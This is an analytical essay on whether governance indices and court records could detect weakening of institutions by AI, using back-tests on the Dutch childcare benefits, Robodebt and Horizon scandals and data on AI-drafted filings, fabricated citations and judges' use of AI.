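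1. Researchers choose a model whose training ended before the first year it will score, and they keep an unchanged copy.
2. They fix the questions, the instructions and the mix of documents for each country, and they exclude any document that quotes a published governance score.
3. The model scores two successive years of documents separately. The difference between its answers is the predicted change, and a constant slant mostly cancels out.
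4. The researchers publish these predictions before V-Dem's yearly release in March.
5. They then compare the predictions with the changes in the experts' scores, taking both years from the same V-Dem edition.

The main drawback is the delay. A model that finished training in late 2026 could score documents from 2027 and 2028, but the result would have to wait for V-Dem's 2028 scores, which should come out in March 2029. Using a model trained before 2025 to compare 2025 with 2026 would give a result in March 2027, but that model would probably interpret the documents less well.

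The model should have to beat simple rules, such as "nothing changes" or "last year's trend continues". False alarms matter as much as detections because changes are rare. Suppose a model flags 60 percent of the pairs that change and 10 percent of those that don't. With the 2023 numbers, it would raise about 526 correct alarms and 816 false ones, so roughly three in five alarms would be false.

Even this test treats the experts as correct, although they may be late. If a model detected in 2028 that lower courts had begun copying the government's arguments, and the experts noticed only in 2031, the test would count a real warning as a false alarm. Researchers should therefore keep the apparent false alarms and check them against later years' scores. They could also ask lawyers to examine rulings from flagged and unflagged courts without telling them which were which. That would take more work,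 but the result would not depend on V-Dem's experts.

Maerz and Weidmann have outlined a pilot that comes closer to this than either study. A model with web access writes background for the experts and suggests provisional codes, which the researchers compare with V-Dem's scores for 2025. Those scores have been public since March 2026, so the model could find them unless the researchers block access to them. The pilot also concentrates on indicators that respond to events, but slow erosion produces few events.

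### When AI shapes the evidence

A model that scores documents can give inaccurate scores if AI helped write them. Suppose a court adopts an AI drafting tool, and its rulings become longer, clearer and better referenced. The model would probably raise the court's score for legal reasoning, even if the judges had stopped weighing the cases themselves. If the model resembles the drafting tool, it may also miss the tool's mistakes.

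V-Dem keeps its experts' names secret partly because some countries have an incentive to influence their ratings. If a model's scores are based on a public list of documents, a ministry could influence them by using AI to fill those documents with reassuring text. Keeping the list secret would make this harder, but it would also remove one of the attractions of using a model, which is that outsiders can check the scores.

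Indices that rely on people are also exposed to AI-written text. According to Freedom House's *FAQ*, its analysts draw on news articles, reports by governments and non-governmental organisations, field research and contacts in the country. AI-written text can affect the scores through any of the written sources. The contacts and field research offer some protection, because an analyst who talks to a court clerk can learn things that no report contains.

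The experts may also use AI to answer the questions. Davies (2023), in *The potential and pitfalls of text-generating Large Language Models*, tried this with the Global Data Barometer, an expert survey about how countries govern data. He had been its first project director. He asked ChatGPT how complete the legal framework for data sharing was in the United Kingdom and in Malaysia. ChatGPT had done no research, but it gave confident, plausible answers with reasons, often in clearer prose than the survey's human researchers wrote. The Barometer paid one researcher per country a flat fee, so a researcher could have used ChatGPT to save a lot of time without losing any pay. Reviewers mostly checked whether the written reasons supported the answer, and Davies thought ChatGPT's answers would often pass.

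Models can now search for sources, so their answers may be better informed than in 2023. But an expert who copies a model's answers no longer adds an independent opinion. V-Dem's survey would make copying hard to spot, because experts fill it in online and don't have to give reasons for their ratings. However, V-Dem pays so little that it believes few experts take part for the money, which weakens one motive for copying.

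Davies suggested using several experts per country as a defence against chatbot use, and V-Dem already does this. It works if one expert in five relies on a chatbot. But if two of the five copy GPT-4o's answers, and those answers are 0.28 points too low, the simple average falls by about 0.11. V-Dem's measurement model might also give more weight to two experts who copy the same chatbot, because it treats agreement as a sign of reliability.

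Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many V-Dem experts or Freedom House analysts use AI in this way, and there is no obvious public rule against it. V-Dem's account of how it recruits experts and collects their ratings covers impartiality, confidentiality and pay but not AI, and Freedom House's FAQ doesn't mention AI either. Both organisations may give their experts private instructions about AI.

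V-Dem could easily learn more about its experts' use of AI by adding a question to the questionnaire they already complete after the survey, asking which answers they used AI for. Some might not admit it, so researchers could also look at the individual ratings. If an expert disagrees with colleagues on the same questions where a popular chatbot does, the expert has probably been consulting that chatbot.

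AI may soon become an official part of V-Dem's coding. Maerz and Weidmann's pilot prepares for an experiment that would give experts model-written background material while they code the next edition. The material could make their ratings better informed, but it could also pull them towards the model's assessment. If some experts work without it, V-Dem can measure that pull and still have purely human ratings to test models against.

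## Did the indicators catch earlier, quiet failures of institutions?

A back-test checks whether an indicator, as published at the time, would have warned of a failure now known to have happened. Modern AI is too new in courts and agencies to have produced well-documented failures, so the test has to use older ones. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, Australia's Robodebt scheme and the British Post Office's Horizon prosecutions fit well. In each, officials trusted an automated system over the people accused on the basis of its output, in a country that usually ranks among the best governed.

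The cases are only analogies for today's AI. Horizon was buggy accounting software, and Robodebt relied on arithmetic. The Dutch tax authority used a model that learned from past applications, but used it to choose which applications staff would check. None of these systems could draft a ruling or summarise a file. The similarity is that people kept their formal rights to appeal or defend themselves, but for years those rights helped most of them very little.

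| | Dutch childcare benefits | Robodebt | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2009, when the tax authority chose to reclaim benefits in full | 2015 | 1999 |
| Early warnings on record | 2012, officials to their minister; August 2017, ombudsman | 2016, tribunal decisions; March 2017, ruling that the method was unlawful | 2003, court-ordered expert; 2009, trade press |
| Official turning point | November 2019, a government committee finds bias | November 2019, the government stops relying on averaging alone | December 2019, the Post Office settles in court |
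| People harmed | 25,000 to 35,000 labelled as acting in bad faith | 526,000 given false debts | About 10,000 eligible for redress |

### Dutch childcare benefits

The Netherlands has helped parents pay for childcare since 2005. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, traces the scheme's problems to 2004, when the cabinet rejected a hardship clause that government advisers had recommended. The clause would have let the tax authority depart from the rules in extreme cases, but the cabinet thought exceptions would slow down a system that had to run like a machine.

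In 2009 the tax authority asked the state's lawyer whether it could cancel a parent's whole benefit if the parent had not paid their own share of the childcare costs. The lawyer saw room for a proportionate approach and called full cancellation only "arguable", but the authority chose full cancellation. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld this approach, and the authority later applied it to paperwork errors such as a missing signature. Parents on the lowest incomes had received the largest benefits, so they had to repay the most.

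Enforcement became harsher in 2013, after the media reported that a Bulgarian gang had been claiming other benefits from fake addresses. The authority began stopping payments to whole groups of parents who used a suspect childcare organisation, before checking any of them individually. It also used a risk model to select applications for extra checks. The Dutch data protection agency later found the model discriminatory because one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship.

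In late 2012, officials warned the responsible minister about the consequences for parents. That December the Council of State upheld full repayment again, and the same officials then advised him to enforce it. Letters from parents reached another minister in 2013 and 2014. In March 2017 an adviser inside the benefits office wrote that it had made errors and should compensate one group of parents. The adviser's managers did not tell the minister, and the memo became public only in 2020.

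The national ombudsman published a report on that group of 232 families in August 2017. A month later the minister told parliament there was no evidence that the parents had suffered unnecessarily, an answer he later called idiotic. His successor treated the group as an isolated case until 2019. By then journalists and members of parliament were pressing him, and in October of that year the Council of State abandoned its strict reading of the law.

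Between 2012 and 2019 the authority labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent, which denied them an affordable repayment plan. A random check found that the label was unjustified in 94 percent of cases by present-day criteria. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes.

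The inquiry gives several reasons why the warnings failed. Two ministries shared responsibility, and each could shift it to the other. Ministers heard about particular childcare organisations but did not ask how many other parents were in the same position. Routine progress reports covered volumes, targets and performance indicators, a weakness the Social Europe essay also finds in governments' use of output figures. The anti-fraud work also had to recover its own cost of €25 million a year by cutting incorrect payments, so a fall in benefits paid looked like success.

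### Robodebt

Australia's scheme tried to find welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a man earns 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, loses his job, and correctly reports no income while he claims benefits in the second half. His average is 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so he appears to have hidden 1,000 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights he was on benefits. The department then left it to him to prove that he hadn't.

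Carney (2026), in *Australian Social Services Scandals*, cites the department's own data showing that fewer than one in ten recipients had stable incomes. He counts 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The scheme's repayments, write-offs and compensation total about 2.4 billion dollars, including a further settlement in 2025.

Carney is a law professor who also sat part-time on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears appeals against welfare decisions. The tribunal had questioned averaging since 2016, and on 8 March 2017 Carney gave the first of five rulings that explained why the method was unlawful. The department could have appealed or changed the method but did neither. The Australian Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* quotes a minister in the next government who said the tribunal had decided against the department at least 424 times.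 He was a political opponent of those responsible, but he was citing the findings of a royal commission, an independent public inquiry.

The department risked little by ignoring the tribunal, because each loss cost it only one person's debt, while an appeal to a higher court could have produced a ruling against the whole scheme. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official in charge of the department's internal reviews told the commission she had never read a key 2017 ruling.

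The press also spoke out. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, dates heavy public criticism to the end of 2016, three years before the government stopped raising debts based on income averages alone. Carney describes an "almost total breakdown" of the checks that tribunals and ombudsmen were supposed to provide.

### Horizon

The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, in September 1999. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees already knew Horizon could show losses that had never occurred. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, complained almost at once. Their contracts made them liable for shortfalls unless they could prove they were not at fault, and Horizon had replaced the paper records they would have needed. The Post Office brought its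 own prosecutions in England and Wales and used Horizon's figures as evidence from 2000 to 2013.

Computer Weekly's *Post Office Horizon scandal explained* describes a warning from 2003. The Post Office was suing a subpostmaster in Lancashire, and the judge ordered it to appoint an IT expert. When the expert found problems with Horizon, the Post Office paid her off and had her sign a non-disclosure agreement. Another subpostmaster, Alan Bates, contacted Computer Weekly in 2004, but it printed nothing until 2009, when it reported on seven cases after a second man had come forward with the same story.

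Forensic accountants hired by the Post Office raised serious concerns in 2013, and the Post Office ended their work two years later. It settled only in December 2019, after 555 subpostmasters had sued it. The inquiry estimates that about 10,000 people are now eligible for redress. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports that roughly 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongfully prosecuted.

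The Post Office not only ignored the signal but also told helpline callers that nobody else was having problems, so hundreds of people with the same complaint each believed they were alone. Computer Weekly also reports that Fujitsu told one subpostmaster it had reproduced the bug he found, but would not warn the others. The courts didn't make up for this. *What went wrong with Horizon* (Bentham's Gaze, 2021) lists the legal system's lack of scepticism towards computer evidence among the causes.

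### What the scores showed

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of these events with the governance indicators, so the one below uses public data. It is incomplete because it has a nearly continuous World Bank series only for the Netherlands and no V-Dem scores for any of the three countries. The figures come from HistorySaid's *Netherlands Rule of Law 2010s* and *Netherlands Rule of Law 2020s*, which republish the Bank's rule of law scores. They are later figures than those published at the time, which if anything should make the indicator look better.

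| Year | World Bank rule of law score, Netherlands | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1.81 | Full repayment is now standard practice |
| 2013 | 1.83 | The authority sets up its new anti-fraud team |
| 2014 | 1.97 | More letters from parents reach a minister |
| 2016 | 1.85 | Officials propose labelling parents with large debts as malicious by default |
| 2017 | 1.76 | The ombudsman reports |
| 2019 | 1.73 | The Council of State reverses itself |
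| 2020 | 1.71 | The parliamentary inquiry reports |
| 2021 | 1.70 | The government resigns over the scandal |

The score peaked in 2014, when the crackdown was fully under way. It then fell for years, but this is weak evidence of an early warning. Most of the fall up to 2016 only reversed a jump of about 0.15 in 2014, and the score did not drop below its 2010 level until 2017, the year the ombudsman went public. It fell only 0.03 between 2019 and 2021, when the scandal was widely known and brought down a government.

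HistorySaid's *Netherlands* pages for 2006 and 2021 both rank the country twelfth in the world, with a score of 1.77 in 2006 and 1.70 in 2021. Over the same period, Austria's and Sweden's scores each fell by 0.15 and Iceland's fell by 0.17, so someone looking for a hidden failure in these scores would have started with those countries rather than the Netherlands.

The British score rose by almost 14 percent in 2006, to 1.77, while the Post Office was prosecuting subpostmasters. By 2021 the United Kingdom was no longer among the top sixteen, so its score was at most 1.64. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 Horizon convictions in a single judgment that year, but much else had happened in British politics since 2006, and two data points are not enough to explain the fall. Australia's score fell from 1.76 to 1.64 over the same fifteen years, but without the yearly figures it is impossible to say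 how much of the fall came during Robodebt.

One assessment of Australia was published close to the time. The Sustainable Governance Indicators (SGI), expert ratings of mostly rich countries, cover whether independent courts keep the administration within the law. SGI's *Rule of Law* (2020) gave Australia 9 out of 10 and praised its "strong judicial oversight of executive decisions". SGI's *To what extent do independent courts control whether government and administration act*, from the 2022 edition, lists Australia at 10 and repeats the praise. Its remark that courts frequently review administrative decisions was true, but the tribunal had reviewed Robodebt debts for years and the department had carried on regardless.

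The World Justice Project's scores are no more informative about the Dutch case. The Netherlands ranked eighth of 142 countries in World Justice Project (2024) and ninth of 143 in World Justice Project (2025). The later release reports that civil justice weakened in the Netherlands, but also that it weakened in 68 percent of countries.

The World Justice Project's household surveys were its best chance of hearing from victims, but there were too few victims to noticeably affect the results. Its *WJP Rule of Law Index 2015* (2015) describes samples of 1,000 people per country, drawn from the three largest cities. If the people harmed had been spread evenly among adults, the samples would have included about two of the Dutch parents, about 27 Australians with Robodebt debts and probably no subpostmasters. Even if all 27 Australians had given the worst possible answer to a question scored from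 0 to 1, the national average would have moved by less than 0.03.

V-Dem's scores would be harder to test fairly. V-Dem first released its data in the mid-2010s, after the Post Office had stopped prosecuting, so all its scores for the Horizon prosecutions are retrospective. V-Dem also revises past scores, but its archived editions would give a researcher the scores as first published for Robodebt and the later Dutch years. Researchers can already check whether V-Dem's questions covered what went wrong.

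The index of judicial constraints would probably have missed all three failures, even if its experts had been perfectly informed. The Dutch inquiry concluded that the administrative courts had neglected their duty to protect citizens, but it did not report that anyone had pressured them, and V-Dem counts a court as independent if it sincerely agrees with the government. Australia's department disregarded hundreds of adverse tribunal decisions, but V-Dem's compliance questions are about courts. The British courts convicted people in cases that mattered little to ministers at the time, and V-Dem's independence questions are about cases that matter to the government.

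V-Dem's separate rule of law index had a better chance of catching the Dutch failure because it also includes access to justice and impartial public administration, according to Our World in Data's *Rule of Law index* (2025). An expert who knew about the Dutch parents in 2014 would have had good reason to lower both ratings, but at that time even the ministers knew only about scattered cases.

### Hungary and Poland: courts weakened on purpose

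Governance indicators have a better record when a government weakens courts deliberately. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary, in power from 2010, changed the constitution and put loyal judges on the Constitutional Court. Poland's Law and Justice party, which took office in 2015, lowered the retirement age for judges to remove some it considered disloyal. Both governments passed laws through parliament and kept holding elections. *Autocratic Legalism and the Measures of Democracy* (Rohlfing and Wind, 2022) compared how three indices handled these changes.

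Polity5, the oldest of the three, did worst. It still classed both countries as full democracies in 2018, the last year of its data. It rates how leaders gain power, how people take part in politics and the formal limits on the executive, but does not score the rule of law or press freedom separately.

The Freedom House index in the comparison was *Nations in Transit*, which covers 29 countries in Central Europe and Central Asia. It averages seven ratings, including one for the courts, each on a scale from 1 to 7. If a country's rating for courts fell by two points and nothing else changed, its overall score would drop by less than 0.3. The top category, "consolidated democracy", is about two points wide, twice the width of the others, so a country near the top could lose a great deal before its label changed.

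Rohlfing and Wind judged V-Dem the best of the three, because users can follow each component separately and small changes show up in the scores. The Loop's *Autocratic legalism* notes that V-Dem's 2021 report ranked Poland first and Hungary second among the countries moving towards autocracy, so V-Dem clearly detected both cases at the time.

It was not an especially early one, since Orbán had been in office for more than ten years. Rohlfing and Wind also used the versions of the data sets available when they wrote, so their results show which index best describes the decline in retrospect, not which would have shown it first. They studied two countries they already knew to be in decline, and a more sensitive index will always look better in such a test, whatever its rate of false alarms. They acknowledge that V-Dem's sensitivity could lead people to mistake an isolated setback for a trend.

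Even with those reservations, the contrast with the three scandals is strong. A law that retires judges early is passed by a vote on a known date and has an obvious beneficiary, so experts can easily read about it. V-Dem also asks them directly about purges and court packing. In the Netherlands, Australia and Britain, nobody removed a judge, and the damage was spread over thousands of files that no country specialist would open. If routine use of AI weakened a court, the damage would probably also be spread over many files, rather than visible in a single law like Poland's.

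### Where the earliest signals came from

In all three scandals, the first good evidence came from people who dealt with individual cases: a caseworker's superior, a tribunal member, an expert witness, and a man who could not balance his accounts. The institutions could close each case separately, by writing off one debt or paying for one person's silence, and they avoided adding the cases up. A simple count of tribunal decisions that rejected income averaging would have exposed Robodebt by 2017.

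But no single count would have worked in all three countries. Appeal results would have been falsely reassuring in the Netherlands, because the highest court sided with the tax authority until October 2019. Verdicts would have been just as misleading in Britain. The inquiry estimates that only about 7.5 percent of the people prosecuted were acquitted, and some of those convicted had pleaded guilty out of fear. Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in Hampshire, admitted false accounting because the Post Office offered to drop a theft charge if she did. The useful number for Horizon was how many callers reported unexplained shortfalls to the helpline.

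Some errors produce no complaints to count. Carney describes one in how the Australian welfare agency divided people's earnings between payment periods. It began by accident in 2004, and nobody detected it until 2020. The resulting over- and underpayments were small, and recipients had little chance of noticing them. Of these cases, this may be the closest to the erosion that worries Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, and it lasted longer than either Robodebt or the Post Office's Horizon prosecutions.

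Hindsight also makes these signals look clearer than they were. Ministers and editors get many letters from people who wrongly blame a computer or an official. All three scandals are known failures, so they show that warnings existed, but not how often similar warnings are false alarms. To estimate that, researchers would have to examine a sample of programmes that drew many complaints, including programmes that turned out to be sound.

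### Is it fair to expect a national score to catch one programme?

V-Dem and the World Bank describe whole countries and never claimed to detect a faulty benefits programme. The Netherlands may well have been one of the twelve best places in the world to have a legal dispute even while its tax authority was ruining thousands of families. Similarly, the Horizon claimants, who number about 10,000, are a tiny share of the British population. An index that dropped sharply for each scandal of this size would swing from year to year and be useless for comparing countries such as Britain and Belarus.

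This argument is a convincing defence of the people who make the indices, but a less convincing reason to be relaxed about high scores, because the failures involved more than one office. The Dutch inquiry blamed parliament, ministers and the administrative courts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined government lawyers, the tribunal, the ombudsman and the information commissioner as checks that had not stopped the scheme or could not. British criminal courts accepted Horizon's figures for over a decade. A rule of law score is supposed to summarise the quality of these bodies, and the programmes tested them unusually hard.

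The same weaknesses appeared elsewhere. In August 2025, two years after the royal commission reported, Australia's ombudsman found that officials were running another automated welfare system unlawfully. Carney reports that one reason was that nobody had updated the software after a change in the law made certain penalties discretionary. In Britain, Computer Weekly reported in *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) that the welfare department had itself prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters, with the Post Office's support.

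Governments also use the indices as warnings, whatever their makers intended. Rohlfing and Wind note that the European Commission consults Freedom House when preparing its yearly rule of law reports. An official who watches a national score for damage from AI would be using it in a similar way.

The back-test does not rule out that a national score might register harm from AI. Each of these scandals involved one programme, whereas AI could affect many courts and agencies in the same few years. Far more people would be harmed, and experts would hear about it from several sources. But the score would move only after the damage had spread, and the first claimants affected, like the Lancashire subpostmaster in 2003, would already have been harmed.

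## What early signs can be measured in courts?

The earliest evidence of the Dutch, Australian and British scandals was in individual cases, and courts document individual cases better than most institutions do. Researchers can often look up when a case began, who had a lawyer, how it ended and what the judge wrote. They can already use these records to show that AI has changed what people send to courts, but it is much harder to tell whether AI has changed how judges decide.

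### More people without lawyers

For two decades, about 11 percent of civil cases in US federal courts involved people who represented themselves. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that this share had reached 16.8 percent by the 2025 fiscal year, leaving out prisoners' cases. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, while the number brought by lawyers hardly changed. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found a similar rise in the share of self-represented plaintiffs, which reached 22.3 percent in the last quarter of that year.

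AI is a likely cause. The growth was strongest in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened, and almost absent in patent and securities cases. Shah and Levy also ran Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, on 200 complaints from each year. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the growth, because everyone got access to chatbots at the same time, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

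State courts, which handle over 90 percent of US civil cases, show a similar pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints that researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. The share among people without lawyers there rose from 19 percent in 2024 to 72 percent in 2026, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026).

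Like a jump in benefit appeals, this surge could mean that more people have access to justice, or that courts have more cases than their judges can properly consider.

Some evidence points to wider access to the courts. Cohen-Sasson found that complaints with signs of AI drafting came disproportionately from first-time filers, so a few habitual litigants can't account for them. In Shah and Levy's data, self-represented cases that settled within six months rose from about 390 to more than 900 a quarter, and plaintiffs usually get something from a settlement. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) reports that many judges find AI-assisted cases easier to rule on.

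Other evidence points to overload. Every motion, response, order or hearing notice adds an entry to a case's docket. By mid-2025, self-represented cases were producing 158 percent more entries per court in their first six months than before AI, because there were more cases and each had more entries. Yet the share of cases finished within six months had not changed. If judges gave these cases the same total hours as before, they spent about 60 percent less time on each entry, on average. But judges may have worked longer or relied more on their staff, and many of the extra entries may have needed little attention.

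Cohen-Sasson found that judges dismissed 61.1 percent of AI-flagged complaints and 53.6 percent of comparable unflagged ones. The flagged cases could have been weaker, or judges could have become impatient with AI-written complaints, and dismissal rates alone can't show which. Shah and Levy found little change in outcomes overall, which is consistent with this gap. If AI drafted about 14 percent of complaints, as Cohen-Sasson estimates for the types of case in that study, a gap of 7.5 points would raise the overall dismissal rate by only about one point.

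Four kinds of extra data would help to separate the two explanations:

| Data to collect | Expected result if access has widened | Expected result if courts are overloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of people with legal problems | Fewer people give up without seeking a remedy | Could go either way |
| Independent lawyers' ratings of complaints from before and after the surge | Judges let sound complaints proceed as often as before | Judges dismiss more of the sound complaints |
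| Time logs from a sample of judges | Time per case holds steady | Time per case falls, including in cases with lawyers |
| Share of the losing side's main arguments that rulings answer | Holds steady | Falls |

The ratings are the most useful of these, because they would show what happened to people with good claims. The lawyers doing the rating should not know when a complaint was filed or how the case ended. Both explanations could also be right, with more people getting into court and fewer of them getting a proper hearing.

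### Fabricated citations

AI models sometimes invent court cases or quotations from real ones. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with such material, recording who used AI, what was false and what penalty followed. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions involve people without lawyers.

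The database has grown quickly, from 129 cases in about May 2025 (The Decoder, *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*) to 712 by late December (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and more than 1,200 by early April 2026 (OPB, *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*, 2026). By 10 October it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal technology vendor. In Britain, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) listed 100 confirmed and suspected cases by late October.

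These totals average fewer than three new cases a day in the second half of 2025 and about five a day in 2026. The daily rate seems to have stopped rising, since it was about the same from January to April as from April to October. AI use was still spreading, so perhaps a smaller share of AI-written filings now contains made-up material. But judges may also have stopped writing a decision about each such filing, and Charlotin may be unable to add cases any faster.

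The count is a poor measure of whether courts are getting weaker, because it includes only problems that somebody noticed and a court responded to, as a healthy court should. It may rise only because more people use AI or more judges check citations, and it could fall because judges have stopped checking.

Counting the false citations that end up in rulings would be more informative. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge unwittingly issued an order containing bogus citations from a lawyer's proposed draft. Ars Technica's *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* quotes an expert who expects more such cases because busy judges often ask lawyers to draft orders.

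A court system could measure how often its rulings cite invented cases without waiting for someone to complain. Software can compare every citation in every published ruling with a database of real cases, and both Charlotin and the Free Law Project already offer tools for checking citations. Running the same check on rulings from before 2022 would show how many apparent inventions are just typing errors. A pending bill would give New York a reason to run these checks, because it would prohibit judges from relying on fabricated legal authority in their rulings (Observer Today, *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions*, 2026).

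This check would miss false statements about real cases, because catching those requires reading the decisions. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a Delaware lawyer whose AI-assisted brief contained made-up quotations attributed to real decisions. His corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions.

### How judges use AI

Jaitley, Linna and colleagues ran the best survey so far, published in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026). In late 2025 they wrote to 502 randomly chosen US federal judges, and 112 replied. More than 60 percent of those who replied had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4 percent used one weekly or daily. ABA Journal's *AI use by federal judges is broad but infrequent, new study shows* reports that 30 percent used AI for legal research and 15.5 percent for reviewing documents. Only 1.8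 percent used it to draft documents for filing, according to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026).

That last figure amounts to two judges. With a sample this small, the true share could easily be as high as 6 percent, even if the judges who replied were typical. They may not have been, because nearly four in five judges did not reply, and those who draft with AI had a reason to keep quiet.

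Judges may also not know when their staff use AI. In 2025, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained invented material. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Admit AI Use After Rulings Are Flagged* (2025) reports that an intern had used ChatGPT to research Neals's order, which quoted passages that did not exist in the cases it cited. Wingate's clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* quotes Wingate's explanation that the ruling was "a draft that should have never been docketed".

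Neals said the intern had broken an unwritten rule against using AI, which he has since put in writing. If he had answered a survey before the error was discovered, he would presumably have said that his chambers did not use AI for research.

Minnesota Lawyer (2026) notes that attorneys in the two cases alerted the judges to the mistakes. Those attorneys knew the files and had reason to read the rulings closely. Where neither side has a lawyer, a similar error could easily go unnoticed. Two known cases are therefore weak evidence of how often this happens.

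Official guidance is easy to count but shows even less about how courts use AI. The US federal judiciary's interim guidance of July 2025 lets courts try AI tools but warns judges against delegating core functions such as deciding cases. Guidance for judges in England and Wales accepts AI for tasks such as summarising but advises against using it for legal research. Several US states' highest courts have their own policies. In the survey by Jaitley and colleagues, one in three judges permitted AI in their chambers, 20 percent formally prohibited it, and about a quarter had no official policy. It would be good if more judges had a policy, but Neals already had one, so counting policies does not show whether chambers follow them.

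All of these figures measure adoption, so they don't distinguish uses of AI that probably improve a judge's reasoning from uses that replace it. A judge who writes a ruling and then asks a model for the strongest objections to it would tell a survey that they use AI, and so would a judge who signs a model's draft after a glance.

### How much of a court's writing comes from AI?

Researchers who don't want to rely on judges' own accounts can look for signs of AI in their rulings, usually by checking for words that language models use more often than people do.

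Suppose a word such as "underscores" appears in 10 percent of a court's rulings from before 2022, and in 30 percent of test rulings that a model has drafted. In 2026 it appears in 12 percent of the court's rulings. If a is the share of rulings drafted by AI, then:

12% = (1 − a) × 10% + a × 30%

This gives a = 10 percent. With 10,000 rulings, the margin of error from chance alone is about three percentage points either way.

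In practice, researchers use many words at once. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) applies the method to scientific papers. For each sentence, it calculates how likely that combination of words would be if a person had written it, and how likely if AI had rewritten it. It then estimates the share of AI-rewritten sentences by finding the value that makes the whole collection most likely.

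The method is much less informative about a single ruling. In the example, AI drafts containing "underscores" make up 3 percent of all rulings (30 percent of 10 percent), and human rulings containing it make up 9 percent (10 percent of 90 percent). So humans wrote three out of four rulings with the word. This doesn't matter in a large collection, because the calculation allows for human use of the word. But anyone who accused a judge of using AI because a ruling contained it would usually be wrong. Checking for many words reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

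Newer detectors do much better on single texts. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four and found that Pangram almost never mistook human writing for AI writing, or the reverse, on their texts. Legal writing seems to be harder. Stanford HAI reports that one detector flagged from 10 to 98 percent of the same set of Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. The Stanford researchers therefore calibrated their tools on filings that almost certainly involved AI, because judges had found fabricated citations in them. Anyone studying rulings would lack such a set, since so few judges have admitted using AI to help write their rulings.

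Editing can defeat both methods. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a test of seven older detectors on college admission essays written by ChatGPT. After ChatGPT revised the essays in more literary language, the best detection rate fell from 100 to 13 percent. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites a study in which paraphrasing cut detection from 70.3 to 4.6 percent. It also warns that detectors have disproportionately flagged non-native English speakers, who may be common among litigants without lawyers.

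Estimates for large collections can also be wrong if many writers make the same edits. Suppose judges learn that "underscores" is seen as a sign of AI and delete it from half of the AI drafts that contain it. The word then appears in 10.5 percent of rulings, and the estimated AI share falls from 10 to 2.5 percent even though AI use hasn't fallen. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) found that this kind of change has already happened in science, where "delve" and "intricate" became less common in paper abstracts soon after researchers named them as signs of ChatGPT.

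The estimate can also be too high. If judges pick up "underscores" from reading AI-written briefs, the estimate rises even if they write every word themselves. New staff can have the same effect. Czuma (2026), in *The em-dash em-beds in Congress*, found that the rate of em-dashes in congressional press releases more than doubled in 2025, but could not rule out that staff hired after the 2024 election were partly responsible. Many US judges replace their law clerks every year or two, so the style of their rulings could change for the same reason.

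A researcher can reduce these problems by using earlier rulings from the same court as the benchmark and by ignoring words tied to a topic, such as "tariff". They can also test the method on rulings from 2021, for which the estimate should be close to zero. There appears to be no published estimate of this kind for judgments, although many courts publish enough judgments to make one. Even a good estimate would measure only the adoption of AI.

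### Similarity, speed and reversals

Similarity between rulings is a closer measure of how judges reason. If judges rely on the same model, their rulings may increasingly share phrases, cite the same few precedents and take up the issues in the same order, all of which software can measure. Shah and Levy leave whether cases are becoming more alike to future work, and there seem to be no published figures on AI's effect on similarity.

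Rulings might also become more alike for good reasons. Courts are supposed to treat like cases alike, and standard wording saves time and avoids mistakes. The filings may also have changed first, since judges who answer similar AI-written complaints will write similar rulings. Researchers should therefore compare rulings with the filings they answer. It would be worrying if a court's rulings converged while the complaints stayed as varied as before, or if rulings repeated more and more of the government's wording. Judges copied from lawyers' drafts long before AI, so this comparison also needs figures from earlier years.

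Time per decision is easier to get but harder to interpret, because a court may decide faster when its judges have less routine work or when they are thinking less. Court databases also usually record only the time from filing to closure, most of which is waiting.

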